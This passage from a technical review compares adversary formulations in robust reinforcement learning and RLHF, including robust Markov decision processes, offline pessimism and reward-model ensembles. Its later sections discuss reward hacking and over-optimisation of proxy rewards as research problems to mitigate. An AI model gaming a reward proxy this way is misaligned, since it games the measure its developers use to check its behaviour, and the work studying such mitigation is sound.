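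Their program records how often at least one of eight attempts at a prompt succeeds and sorts the prompts into bins of ten percentage points, so a prompt can change bins as the model improves. One adversary gives more weight to bins with a high average loss. A separate method leaves the weights alone and moves attempts between bins, keeping the average at four per prompt. In theory, the best number of attempts per prompt is proportional to the square root of the variance in a bin's training signal. For example, if two equally common bins have variances of 1 and 9, their prompts should get two and six attempts each, respectively.

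The table shows how often at least one of eight attempts succeeded on the test problems.

| Qwen3 model | GRPO | Reweighted prompts | Redistributed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.74% | 55.68% | 56.14% |
| 4 billion | 56.31% | 63.70% | 62.27% |
| 8 billion | 62.04% | 67.60% | 67.75% |

The gains are substantial, but protecting the worst group may not have caused them, since redistributing attempts worked about as well. Late in training, the adversary put most of its weight on prompts that the model solved in 60–90% of the recorded trials, rather than on the hardest ones. GRPO's scoring may explain this. The relative scores for a prompt average zero however hard the prompt is, so a high loss in this method does not mean a high failure rate. When every attempt fails, all the relative scores are zero, and extra weight on the prompt leaves them at zero.

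A separate test on MATH, a set of competition problems, is more direct evidence. The first-attempt success rate in the worst group was 33.92% with GRPO, 37.7% with a simpler form of group DRO and 39.6% with the new method. Still, difficulty bins are a way to find useful training problems, and they do not identify a population that might suffer after release. A group of medical questions, for example, could be scattered across all the bins.

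### Whose disadvantage counts

The group with the lowest reward under a reward model does not necessarily have the strongest moral claim. People who want a chatbot to insult a minority may get the lowest reward because the model refuses, and MaxMin-RLHF would train it to refuse them less. *Position* (2026), a paper subtitled "Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws", objects to treating raters' preferences as automatically correct. It supports the criticism of averaging everyone into one reward, but points out that a need for constraints is recognised in the leading pluralist frameworks. A developer could, for example, rule out certain harms before comparing how well the remaining policies serve each group.

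The size of the harm also matters, since one group may be slightly annoyed by long answers while another gets wrong advice about medicines. Preference data record which answer people choose, so a consistent choice about style can look the same as one about safety. The max-min rule also ignores group size, so a small improvement for a thousand people can outweigh a large loss for a million.

Defenders of the worst-group rule can reply that averaging is also a moral choice. It gives each group influence in proportion to the data that group supplied, which may only reflect which people were cheapest for the developer to recruit. That is a good reason to reject the average as a neutral default, but it does not show that the lowest reward should decide everything. Explicit priorities like those in *Who Should We Listen to More?* at least let other people see the judgement and dispute it.

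## The case for one adversary facing the whole policy: robust reinforcement learning

A system that acts in several steps changes the situations it faces next. A robot that brakes late ends up in a different place, and an assistant that gives bad advice gets different follow-up questions. An adversary over the dynamics, which controls how the world responds to each action, can therefore do harm at every step. It could pick the worst response separately in each situation, or pick one world at the start and keep it fixed while the policy acts. The argument for a single choice is that a policy runs in only one world, and separate choices can combine into a world that could not exist.

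### Markov decision processes

The usual model of such a system is a Markov decision process, which Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes as a list of states, a list of actions, a reward for each step and a set of transition probabilities. The transition probability P(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. It depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the system got there. The score of a policy π is its expected discounted return,

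R(π, P) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ is below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one.

If the developer knows P, dynamic programming finds the best policy. Let v(s) be the highest return that any policy can get from state s. These values satisfy the Bellman equation,

v(s) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)], summed over s′.

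A program starts with any guess for v, puts it into the right-hand side to get a new guess, and repeats. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so 22 rounds are enough to reduce it to a tenth when γ = 0.9. The resulting policy takes one fixed action in each state, and no other policy does better from any starting state.

A robust Markov decision process replaces the known P with an uncertainty set U, and the developer looks for

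max over π of min over P in U of R(π, P).

In Grand-Clément's basic version, the adversary sees the policy and then chooses P once, before the first step. Whether this makes the adversary global depends on the shape of U. If U contains every combination of the responses allowed in separate states, one choice from U gives the adversary as much freedom as a separate choice in each state. Such a set is called "rectangular" because a rectangle contains every pairing of an allowed width with an allowed height. A diagonal line across the rectangle spans the same widths and heights but contains only some of the pairings.

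### One unknown probability in two states

Suppose an assistant gives short answers in its phone app and long answers on its website, and half of all requests come through each. A fraction p of users want short answers and the rest want long ones. The developer knows only that p lies between 0.2 and 0.8. An answer succeeds with probability p in the app and 1 − p on the website, so the average success rate is ½p + ½(1 − p) = 0.5 for every p.

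An adversary that picks one p for both states can do no damage. If it can choose p separately for each state, it sets p to 0.2 in the app and 0.8 on the website, and the success rate drops to 0.2. We can add a third option, medium-length answers, which satisfy 40% of users everywhere.

| Answers in the app and on the website | p = 0.2 | p = 0.8 | Worst p chosen separately in each state |
|---|---|---|---|
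| Short, long | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Short, medium | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Medium, medium | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A developer who lets the adversary choose p separately for the app and the website picks medium answers everywhere. That gives up a fifth of the successes to guard against p being 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in the other. The objective is over-conservative if the same people use both, because p then has only one value. If the two have different users, p can differ between them and 0.2 is the correct worst case. The developer can't determine from the mathematics whether the users are the same.

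The protection also depends on how evenly requests are split between the app and elsewhere. If a share w of the requests comes through the app, the worst case under a single p is 0.5 − 0.3 × |2w − 1|, which falls below 0.4 when w is below a third or above two thirds. Even an average of 0.5 doesn't help a team responsible only for the app, where the success rate may still be 0.2.

Short answers in the app are a good choice only when combined with long answers on the website, as the middle row of the table shows. This is a problem for dynamic programming, which chooses the action for each state separately. For the app alone, short answers guarantee 0.2 and medium ones 0.4.

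### Four kinds of uncertainty set

The finest adversary level in this literature is (s,a)-rectangularity, under which the adversary chooses the transition probabilities separately for every state and action. The Bellman equation needs only one change:

v(s) = max over a of min over P(s, a) of Σ P(s, a, s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)].

For each action, the program computes the value under the worst response, then takes the action with the highest such value. As in the ordinary problem, at least one optimal policy takes a fixed action in each state.

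Under s-rectangularity, the adversary chooses separately in each state, but it must make one choice that covers all the actions there. Suppose the assistant may give either short or long answers in the app. Short answers succeed with probability p and long ones with probability 1 − p, and the adversary can set p anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Always using the same length guarantees a success rate of only 0.2. Tossing a coin for each request guarantees 0.5, because the adversary has to fix p before the coin lands. An (s,a)-rectangular adversary could hold both lengths to 0.2 at once, so tossing a coin would also guarantee only 0.2.

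The optimal policy need not choose between actions with equal probability. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, it takes one action with probability √3 − 1, or about 73%, although every number in the problem is an integer or a simple fraction. Dynamic programming still works for s-rectangular sets that are closed and convex (a convex set contains every weighted average of its members), but it requires solving a small max-min problem in each state at every round.

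Factor-based sets, also called r-rectangular, are an attempt to link the states without losing dynamic programming. In the version of Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, the transition probabilities from every state are mixtures of the same r factors,

P(s, a, s′) = Σ uᵢ(s, a) wᵢ(s′), summed over i = 1, …, r.

Each factor wᵢ is a probability distribution over next states. The developer knows the mixture weights uᵢ, and the adversary picks each factor separately from its own set. In a medical model, for example, patients might all get worse at rates that depend on a few underlying causes. *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) reports that the researchers who introduced these sets used robust decision processes to compare two screening guidelines for colorectal cancer.

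At the coarsest level, U can link the states in any way. The assistant with one unknown p belongs at this level if the developer requires the app and website to share p.

| Uncertainty set | The adversary chooses separately for each | Does dynamic programming work? | Must the best policy randomise? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (s,a)-rectangular | state and action | yes | no | easiest |
| s-rectangular and convex | state | yes | sometimes | efficient for common sets, with more work per state |
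| Factor-based (r-rectangular) and convex | factor | only if rewards ignore the next state | no, under the same condition | efficient under the same condition |
| General | nothing (one choice for the whole world) | no | sometimes, and it may need to remember the past | NP-hard |

For a general set, even computing the worst case for one fixed policy is NP-hard. In Grand-Clément's proof, a traveller moves between n places along one-way roads and earns 1 at each visit to the starting place. The adversary chooses the probability of taking each road and tries to keep the traveller away from the start for as long as possible. The probabilities on the roads into each place must add up to 1, as must those on the roads out, which links the adversary's choices across all the places. This rule limits the average time between visits to the start to at most n steps, so the return cannot fall below 1/(1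 − γⁿ). The adversary reaches that bound exactly when some route visits every place once and comes back. Deciding whether such a route exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard.

The difficulty comes largely from the transition probabilities. When these are known and only the rewards are uncertain, as with the reward models used in RLHF, a developer can use linear programming to find the best policy against a finite list of candidate reward functions.

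### Why dynamic programming needs separate choices

Grand-Clément and colleagues proved that rectangular sets are the only ones on which dynamic programming always gives the right worst-case value. This is because dynamic programming splits the adversary's problem into one problem per state, and the answers are consistent only if a single member of U is the worst in every state, a condition they call simultaneous solvability. In the assistant's case, the worst p is 0.2 for the app and 0.8 for the website, so no p is worst for both. Simultaneous solvability is also the condition under which a shared attack does as much damage as attacks tailored to each example.

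Grand-Clément and colleagues show that when rewards don't depend on the next state, a factor-based set gives every policy the same worst-case value as the smallest rectangular set that contains it. The adversary does the most damage by making each factor put its weight on next states with low values. Those values don't depend on which state the system came from, so the worst factor for one state is also the worst for all the others, and the adversary gains nothing by choosing separately for each state. Goyal and Grand-Clément had presented factor-based sets as a less conservative alternative to s-rectangular ones, and in their two numerical examples the factor-based policy did better both in the worst case and under the estimated dynamics. Any such advantage must therefore have come from comparison with a different, less suitable s-rectangular set.

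The link between states does matter if rewards depend on the next state. Suppose the app and the website both lead to a user who wants a short answer with probability p. They share a single factor, so the set is factor-based, but the app earns its reward when the user wants a short answer and the website when the user wants a long one. A low p is therefore worst for the app and a high p for the website. Dynamic programming uses the worst p for each and gives 0.2 instead of 0.5. So the condition that makes factor-based sets tractable also rules out the cases in which they would be less conservative than a rectangular set.

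### Impossible worlds

Critics of rectangularity object that it puts too many improbable worlds in the set. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares a ball with the smallest box around it. The ball limits the total error in the transition probabilities, while the box limits the error in each state separately. At a corner of the box, every estimate is wrong by the maximum amount at once. The ball fills 79% of the box in two dimensions but only 0.25% in ten, and its share keeps shrinking exponentially. In high dimensions, the limit on total error therefore excludes almost all the worlds in the box.

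Comparing volumes exaggerates how much more damage the box allows, though, because the adversary chooses only one point. Suppose that an error in any of n states lowers the return at the same rate. If the ball has radius β and the box extends β in each direction, the box allows n times the damage of an error of β in one state, and the ball allows √n times the damage of that same error. With 100 states, the rectangular adversary can therefore do ten times as much damage as one limited to the ball, which is a serious difference but far from an exponential one. If the return depends on a single state, the ball and the box give the same worst case.

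The ball is a shared budget of the kind discussed earlier for Wasserstein adversaries. Kumar and colleagues point out that it is the union of infinitely many (s,a)-rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the budget among states and actions. The adversary divides the budget once and then acts separately within each share. Kumar and colleagues also argue that the known proofs of NP-hardness don't apply to such balls, because they rely on sets with many separate linear constraints. Their algorithms for evaluating a policy did much better than brute-force search. A developer who wants to link the states may therefore avoid some of the difficulty of the general problem.

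### Opponents, drift and changes of plan

The simplest defence of rectangularity is that it gives a valid guarantee that developers can feasibly compute. Any set U fits inside a rectangular one, and a return guaranteed on the larger set also holds on U. The assistant's success rate is therefore at least 0.2. This bound is loose, but for many problems developers may have no other way to get one.

Another defence of s-rectangularity is that without it, the assistant may abandon its plan halfway. At the outset, short answers in the app and long ones on the website guarantee 0.5. But if a request arrives through the app and the assistant recomputes its worst case from there, short answers guarantee only 0.2, so it switches to a medium answer. It would do the same on the website, and would end up with 0.4 instead of the 0.5 its original plan guaranteed. The best policy thus depends on how likely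 each starting state is. Short answers in the app are best if the request may come from either place, but not if it is sure to come from the app. Grand-Clément proves that for any closed convex uncertainty set that is not s-rectangular, there are rewards and a discount factor for which no single policy is optimal for every probability distribution over starting states. If the set is s-rectangular, such a policy always exists.

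How much this matters depends on when the system plans. A policy whose parameters stay fixed after training keeps to the plan that was best at the outset. An agent that searches for a new plan at every step is not bound to its original one, so the rectangular value of 0.4 is a realistic forecast for that agent.

The strongest defence is that some adversaries do choose anew at each step. A human opponent, for example, watches what a system does and responds. Grand-Clément considers transition probabilities that may change over time, always within U, and distinguishes three cases by what the adversary sees before it chooses. An adversary that sees the current state and action is equivalent to an (s,a)-rectangular one, and an adversary that sees only the state is equivalent to an s-rectangular one. In both cases, links between states in the original U have no effect, because the adversary can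 make inconsistent choices at different times. The links constrain only an adversary that has to choose before it sees the state.

In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a system repeatedly returns to a state with two actions. One action leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, but which is which is initially unknown. Choosing by coin toss every time succeeds half the time. A better policy tosses a coin only once, then uses the result to choose the rewarded action on every later visit. The table gives the guaranteed returns when γ = 0.9.

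| Policy | The good action never changes | The adversary chooses the good action anew at each visit |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin every time | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Learn from the first visit | 4.29 | 0.45 |

A policy can reduce its uncertainty about a fixed world through experience, but not if an adversary keeps choosing anew. A developer who assumes such an adversary gives up nearly half of the achievable return if the world is fixed. But a policy trained on the assumption of a fixed world is badly exploitable if that assumption is wrong.

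Drifting conditions are a weaker argument for rectangularity than opponents are. Suppose that users' preferences change every day, so that p is 0.2 on Monday and 0.8 on Tuesday, but the change does not depend on whether the next request comes through the app or the website. The assistant's expected success rate is still 0.5 every day. It falls to 0.2 only if p is low when the request comes from the app and high when it comes from the website. A hostile user could arrange that, but a gradual change in taste would do so only by coincidence. A developer who expects drift should therefore ask whether it could depend on the state before accepting the drawbacks of protecting against it.

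### Learning from a fixed dataset

The same dispute appears in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns only from recorded decisions and cannot try new ones. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain that it suits settings such as medicine and education, where nobody can simulate patients or students accurately and experiments on them could do harm. The main difficulty is coverage, or how well the data represent the states and actions that a new policy would reach. An action that rarely occurs in the data may look excellent by chance, and a policy chosen to maximise estimated reward will favour actions whose rewards are overestimated.

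Reweighting whole recorded sequences to match what the new policy would do avoids the need to model the world, but very few long sequences may match. If the recorded policy chose between two actions at random for 20 steps and the new policy is deterministic, on average only about one recorded sequence in a million (2²⁰) matches the new policy throughout. Most methods therefore estimate a value function f(s, a), the expected future reward after taking action a in state s and then following the policy, and use the Bellman equation to connect one step to the next.

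Algorithms usually add caution by subtracting a penalty from the estimate for each state and action, with larger penalties where data are scarce. This gives a lower bound on the value at every point, and in effect assumes that every estimate is too high at the same time. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, warn that such pessimism can stop an algorithm from finding good policies.

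Their alternative takes the minimum only once, at the initial state. For each policy π, it works as follows.

1. Start with a class F of candidate value functions, such as all those that a given neural network can represent.
2. For each f in F, compute the average over the data of (f(s, a) − r − γf(s′, π))², where r is the recorded reward, s′ is the recorded next state and f(s′, π) is the value of f there, averaged over the policy's actions. This measures how badly f violates the Bellman equation.
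3. Subtract the lowest average that any function in F achieves when it predicts the same targets, r + γf(s′, π). Without this correction, f would be blamed for randomness in the world that no function could predict.
4. Keep every f whose remaining error is at most ε. These functions form the version space, F(π, ε).

The algorithm then chooses the policy

π̂ = argmax over π of min over f in F(π, ε) of f(s₀, π),

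where s₀ is the initial state. The adversary picks one whole value function for each policy, and that function has to agree with the data about how the states fit together.

The assistant's numbers also fit this setting. Suppose the initial state leads to states A and B equally often in the data, and two candidate functions are consistent with that data. One gives A a value of 0.2 and B a value of 0.8, and the other gives the reverse. Ignoring discounting, both give the initial state a value of 0.5, so the minimum over the two functions is 0.5. A lower bound taken separately at every point uses 0.2 for both A and B, and so gives the initial state a value of 0.2.

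Both ε and the class F restrict the adversary here. Since ε limits the average squared error over the whole dataset, an f that is far off in one state must be more accurate elsewhere, as with the ball and the box. F also excludes some combinations of values. If it contained a function equal to 0.2 in both A and B, and the dataset included neither state, the minimum would fall to 0.2 again. The method is therefore less pessimistic only to the extent that F or the data link the states.

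Xie and colleagues compare the chosen policy π̂ with any other policy π in the class they search. If the data cover the states and actions that π reaches, then with high probability π̂ falls short of π by at most a constant times 1/√n, where n is the number of recorded steps, plus errors due to the limits of F. The constant grows with how much larger the Bellman errors can be where π goes than in the data. Poor coverage adds a second term, which is small if the surviving functions nearly agree about the states that the data miss. The bound holds for every way of dividing states into covered and uncovered, including the most favourable, so nobody has to choose a division in advance.

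This improves on pointwise penalties in two ways. First, the guarantee needs only assumptions that were already standard for data with full coverage, namely that F contains a good approximation to each policy's value function and stays roughly closed under the Bellman update. Penalty methods have no guarantee under these assumptions alone. Second, when rewards and transitions are linear in d known features and there are few actions, the new method needs on the order of d times less data than the best earlier penalty method. With 100 features, that could mean a hundredth of the data, ignoring constants. This saving fits the comparison of the ball and the box, since a worst-case error that is √d times smaller needs about d times less data when errors shrink as 1/√n.

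The algorithm as stated is impractical for large classes because it would have to search the version space of every policy. Xie and colleagues also give a version that replaces the limit ε with a penalty on the Bellman error and improves the policy gradually. This version runs efficiently if the developer can minimise a regularised loss over F, but its guarantee is slightly worse.

### An agent that plans for the worst plausible world

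Offline methods assume that the system stops learning before it acts. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that keeps learning while it acts and tries to avoid disasters its designers never thought to list. The agent considers a countable set of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the entire history so far. It gives each model a prior probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step it selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across the selected models.

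Suppose four models remain and the agent can try a new plan or stick with a familiar one. Values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

| World-model | Probability | Value of the new plan | Value of the familiar plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.04 | 0 | 0.5 |

With β = 0.8, the agent keeps A and B, and the new plan is worth at least 0.8. With β = 0.95, it also keeps C, so the new plan's worst case drops to 0.1 and the agent prefers the familiar plan. The new plan's average value over the four models is 0.75.

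An agent this cautious might never learn that C is wrong, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent also keeps probabilities over models of how the mentor behaves. At each step it samples one world-model and one mentor-model according to their probabilities, and computes X, the value of letting that mentor act in that world. It defers to the mentor if X exceeds Y + Z, where Y is the agent's own worst-case value and Z is a positive random number, or if Y is zero. In the example with β = 0.95, Y is 0.5. If the agent draws model A and a mentor who would try the new plan, X is 0.9, so it defers if Z is below 0.4. This happens 20% of the time if Z is uniform between 0 and 2.

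Cohen and Hutter prove three results, assuming that the true world and the true mentor are among the models and that actual rewards never fall below some positive number. First, in the limit, the agent does at least as well as the mentor. Second, the probability that it asks for help approaches zero. The third, which they call the Probably Respecting Precedent Theorem, concerns events that have never happened before. For any class of events up to a given complexity, the designers can choose the collection of models so that, for each event in the class, a high enough β makes the agent very unlikely ever to be the first to cause it. The designers don't have to describe the event to the agent, so the guarantee can cover failures they cannot define.

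This pessimism biases the agent against all novelty. The theorem applies to a new cure as much as to a new disaster if they are equally complex. A mentor who is willing to try new things can set precedents, but safety at those moments then depends on the mentor. Cohen and Hutter also cite an experiment by Gaskett (2003) in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. No one could run their own agent, because it makes so few assumptions about the world that the probabilities may be impossible to compute in practice.

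This adversary can still be harsh, even though it chooses a whole world-model. The models may depend on the full history, so the collection can include worlds where the rules change from state to state, or where everything goes wrong after the first unfamiliar action. The agent also recomputes its worst case at every step. If it were running the assistant, with p = 0.2 and p = 0.8 both still plausible, it would recompute when a request came in through the app and give a medium-length answer, just as it would if the adversary had chosen p separately for each state.

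## Whether reward uncertainty should be set per response, per prompt or for the whole reward function

A chatbot answering a single prompt faces no unknown dynamics, because its answer is just the words it chooses, but the reward is still uncertain. A reward model trained on human comparisons overrates some answers. A developer can guard against this with an adversary that lowers the score of each response separately, changes the scores of all responses to one prompt within a shared limit, or picks a single reward function that applies to all prompts.

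### Two reward models and three responses

Suppose that two reward models score three responses to a prompt, and the developer does not know which model to trust.

| | Model A | Model B | Lower score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Response 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Response 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the adversary picks the lower score for each response, the best choice is response 3, which guarantees a reward of 2. If the adversary must pick one model for the whole policy, the chatbot can do better by giving responses 1 and 2 half the time each, which has an expected reward of 3 under either model. No policy can guarantee more, because no response has a mean score above 3 across the two models.

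The mix works because the adversary commits to a model before the chatbot randomly picks a response, as with the coin toss under s-rectangularity. If the adversary saw the response first, it would limit the mix's value to 1.

Whichever model is right, half of the answers in the mix are worth only 1. That is acceptable if the chatbot answers many people, each answer matters little and a bad one wastes a minute of someone's time. These are the low-stakes conditions Christiano describes. The mix is unacceptable if a single answer worth 1 could do lasting damage, or if a user who wants such an answer can keep asking. In ten attempts, that user would get at least one with a probability of 99.9%.

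Even then, the average would be safe to use if the scores reflected the harm. If the low scores were −1,000 instead of 1, the mix would guarantee only −497.5, and both adversaries would favour response 3, as they do whenever the low score is below −1. But human comparisons rarely determine how much lower a harmful answer should score. In the usual model of preferences, people choose the better of two answers with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), where g is the gap between the answers' rewards. A gap of 10 already gives 99.995%, so the comparisons provide almost no information about whether the worse answer was useless or fatal. A developer who relies on an expected reward therefore needs some other protection against catastrophic answers.

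### A separate adversary for each response

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start with a probability distribution p over the reward r of one response, which might come from an ensemble of reward models. The adversary replaces p with another distribution Q and pays β for each unit of KL divergence. The response's effective reward is then

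min over Q of E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p) = −β ln E_p[exp(−r/β)].

The algebra is the same as for the reweighting adversary, except that possible rewards replace examples and the sign is reversed. The adversary multiplies the probability of each possible reward r by a factor proportional to exp(−r/β), which favours low rewards.

If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the effective reward is exactly μ − σ²/(2β). As β falls from infinity to zero, the effective reward moves from the mean to the lowest reward that p allows, which for an ensemble is the minimum over its members. The table shows this for response 1 when the developer thinks rewards of 5 and 1 are equally likely.

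| β | Exact effective reward | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| 4 | 2.52 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.35 | −1.00 |

Response 3 keeps its reward of 2 at every β because the models agree about it. It is the best choice when β is below about 1.6, and responses 1 and 2 are better above that. The ensemble minimum is thus the most cautious member of a family, and a developer who finds it too cautious can raise β without changing the adversary's level.

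At β = 0.5 the normal approximation falls below both models' scores, though an adversary restricted to those two scores could not go lower than the smaller one. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw but still recommend the approximation for small ensembles, because a few members provide little information about the rest of the distribution. Even the variance estimate is unreliable, with a relative error of about 71% for five members.

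They also use the same β for the adversary as for the penalty that keeps the policy close to its reference model, while conceding that the two need not be equal. Sharing β makes some sense, because a smaller β lets the policy move further from familiar answers and also strengthens the adversary. But a developer who wants a freer policy then has to accept more pessimism about every response.

In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) apply the minimum without training a separate reward model. Their method, PEPO, trains several DPO models on separate parts of a preference dataset and scores each response by the lowest of their implied rewards. They prove that, for a finite list of prompts and responses, a large enough ensemble is very unlikely to overestimate any response's advantage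 over the typical answer in the data. The proof requires about 3.5 × ln(XA²/δ) members for X prompts, A responses to each and a failure probability of δ. For 1,000 prompts with ten responses each and a failure probability of 5%, that is 51 members.

In the experiments, an ensemble of two or three members was enough to stop the decline that occurs when DPO training continues too long. Larger ensembles did worse on two of the models, because each member was trained on less data. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction following, PEPO's answers beat those of the initial Llama model 76.1% of the time, compared with 70.7% and 69.7% for two other cautious versions of DPO. The results support some pessimism about each response, but a guarantee that covers all responses at once seems to require far more pessimism than training needs.

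### One budget for the responses to a prompt

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set reward uncertainty per prompt. They list the proxy rewards of all n possible responses to a prompt as a vector r̂, and let the adversary choose a distribution of rewards within a Wasserstein distance δ of that vector.

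A policy's expected reward depends on this distribution only through its mean. Wang and colleagues prove that the possible means are exactly the vectors within distance δ of r̂. No mean can lie farther away, because the distance between two averages cannot exceed the average distance, and the adversary can make any vector within δ the mean by putting all the probability on it. So an adversary that can choose a population of disagreeing users is no stronger than one that picks a single vector of scores.

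Under the ℓ1 norm, the absolute errors on all the responses may add up to at most δ. Lowering response i by one unit costs the policy π(i), the probability that it gives that response, so the adversary spends the whole budget on the most likely response. The guaranteed reward is

Σ π(i) r̂(i) − δ × the largest π(i).

The best policy spreads its probability evenly over the k responses with the highest proxy rewards, with k chosen to maximise their mean reward minus δ/k. In the example, where the mean scores are 3, 3 and 2, the policy splits its probability evenly between responses 1 and 2 when δ is below 2, and among all three when δ is above 2.

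Models A and B each differ from the mean scores by 2 on two responses, a total distance of 4, so covering both requires a budget of 4.

| The adversary may choose | Best policy | Guaranteed expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Either model's score for each response | Response 3 | 2 |
| Any scores within an ℓ1 distance of 4 from the mean | All three equally | 1.33 |
| One of the two models | Responses 1 and 2 equally | 3 |

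The ball gives the lowest guarantee because it also contains many vectors that neither model supports, such as (−1, 3, 2). It doesn't account for the models' agreement about response 3, so the adversary could lower that score to −2. A per-prompt adversary is therefore not always milder than a per-response one, since it restricts the total error but may not account for which scores are likely to be wrong.

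The choice of norm also matters. If the adversary could lower every score by up to δ with no limit on the total, every policy would lose exactly δ, and the ranking of policies would not change. Per-response uncertainty can change the ranking only when it is larger for some responses than for others.

The ℓ1 penalty is awkward to apply to a language model because a complete answer has a tiny probability. An answer of 200 words, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of about 7 in ten billion, so the penalty almost vanishes unless δ is enormous. Wang and colleagues rescale the probabilities within a small group of sampled answers and adjust the budget to match. This leaves a deeper problem, which is that a model can spread its probability over a million paraphrases of one bad answer. The formula counts these as a million separate risks, although a reward model that overrates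 one of them probably overrates them all.

### One reward function that fits the data

At the coarsest level, the adversary picks a whole reward function from a plausible set, much as the adversary in Xie and colleagues' offline method picks a whole value function. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, call a function plausible if it fits the human comparisons. Their method, POWER, solves

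max over π of min over r of M(r) + η (E_π[r] − E_π′[r] + βH(π)),

where M(r) measures how badly r predicts the comparisons, η sets the weight of the policy's reward relative to that fit, π′ is a baseline policy and H is a form of entropy that rewards varied answers. The formula subtracts the baseline's reward because comparisons reveal only differences between rewards.

With a large enough class of reward functions, the problem reduces to minimizing a single training loss with no explicit adversary. Minimizing this loss fits the comparisons and raises the probability of the answers people chose. POWER's shortfall against any policy the data cover well is guaranteed to shrink as 1/√N for N comparisons.

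The paper's benchmarks allow a rough test of what the adversary contributes. DPO+SFT comes from a similar max-min problem, with a KL penalty instead of the entropy. SimPO has no adversary but, like POWER, adjusts for answer length. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B models. The comparisons or their prompts come from HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback, and "base" and "chat" describe the starting model.

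| Method | Adversary | Length adjustment | HelpSteer2, base | HelpSteer2, chat | UltraFeedback, base | UltraFeedback, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | no | no | 18.52% | 40.87% | 22.53% | 44.20% |
| DPO+SFT | yes | no | 18.33% | 39.85% | 19.11% | 45.98% |
| SimPO | no | yes | 25.35% | 43.23% | 24.38% | 43.24% |
| POWER | yes | yes | 29.57% | 43.52% | 23.72% | 46.93% |

The method with an adversary did worse in three of the four settings when run without the length adjustment, but better in three of the four when run with it. POWER's large lead over DPO on the first dataset therefore comes more from other parts of the method than from the adversary.

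Pessimism of this kind also has a weakness, which Rashidinejad and Tian show in an example with three possible answers. Although POWER resists a bad answer that wins a rare comparison by luck, it moves away from a good answer that loses one by luck, even if the initial model already favoured it. They add a separate rule that gives the initial model more weight where comparisons are scarce.

### Rewards that correlate with the proxy

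*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) defines the plausible set by correlation with the proxy reward rather than by returning to the comparisons. It assumes that the true reward has a correlation of ρ with the proxy, measured over the situations a reference policy visits and the actions it takes there. The set contains every reward function with that correlation and a fixed mean and variance. If all the functions, including the proxy P, are scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, the worst case has a closed form. Liu and colleagues derive it with Lagrange multipliers, but a shorter derivation gives the same result.

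1. Let w be the ratio between how often the new policy and the reference policy visit a given situation and action. Under the reference policy, w has a mean of 1, and its variance is the chi-squared divergence D between the two policies' visits. Its covariance with P is a, the new policy's average proxy reward.
2. Therefore w = 1 + aP + e, where the remainder e is uncorrelated with P and has a variance of D − a².
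3. Every reward in the set equals ρP + √(1 − ρ²) Z, where Z has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and is uncorrelated with P.
4. The new policy's reward is the reference policy's average of w times the reward, which equals ρa + √(1 − ρ²) × the covariance of e and Z. The adversary makes Z exactly proportional to −e, so the covariance is −√(D − a²).

The guaranteed reward is then

ρa − √(1 − ρ²) × √(D − a²).

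The reference policy scores 0 under every reward in the set, so a positive value guarantees an improvement over it. Suppose ρ = 0.8 and the new policy raises the proxy reward by one standard deviation. The guarantee is 0.2 if D = 2 and −0.24 if D = 4. The same proxy gain is therefore evidence of real improvement only if the policy achieved it without changing its behaviour too much.

An earlier method by Laidlaw and colleagues, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), maximises a − √(1 − ρ²) × √D on this scale. For any policy with a positive a, this expression and the formula of Liu and colleagues are each positive exactly when a² > (1 − ρ²)D. The two methods therefore certify the same policies as improvements and differ only in which one they rank best.

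An adversary that picks one reward function for everything can still be very harsh. The set constrains averages over the reference policy's behaviour, so the adversary can place the disagreement wherever the new policy has moved most. If the reference policy gives some answer once in a million times and the new policy gives it 1% of the time, that answer alone adds about 100 to D. The correlation does not restrict the adversary in situations that the reference policy never visits. One reward function can therefore be as implausible as many separate choices, unless something else constrains how its values relate to each other.

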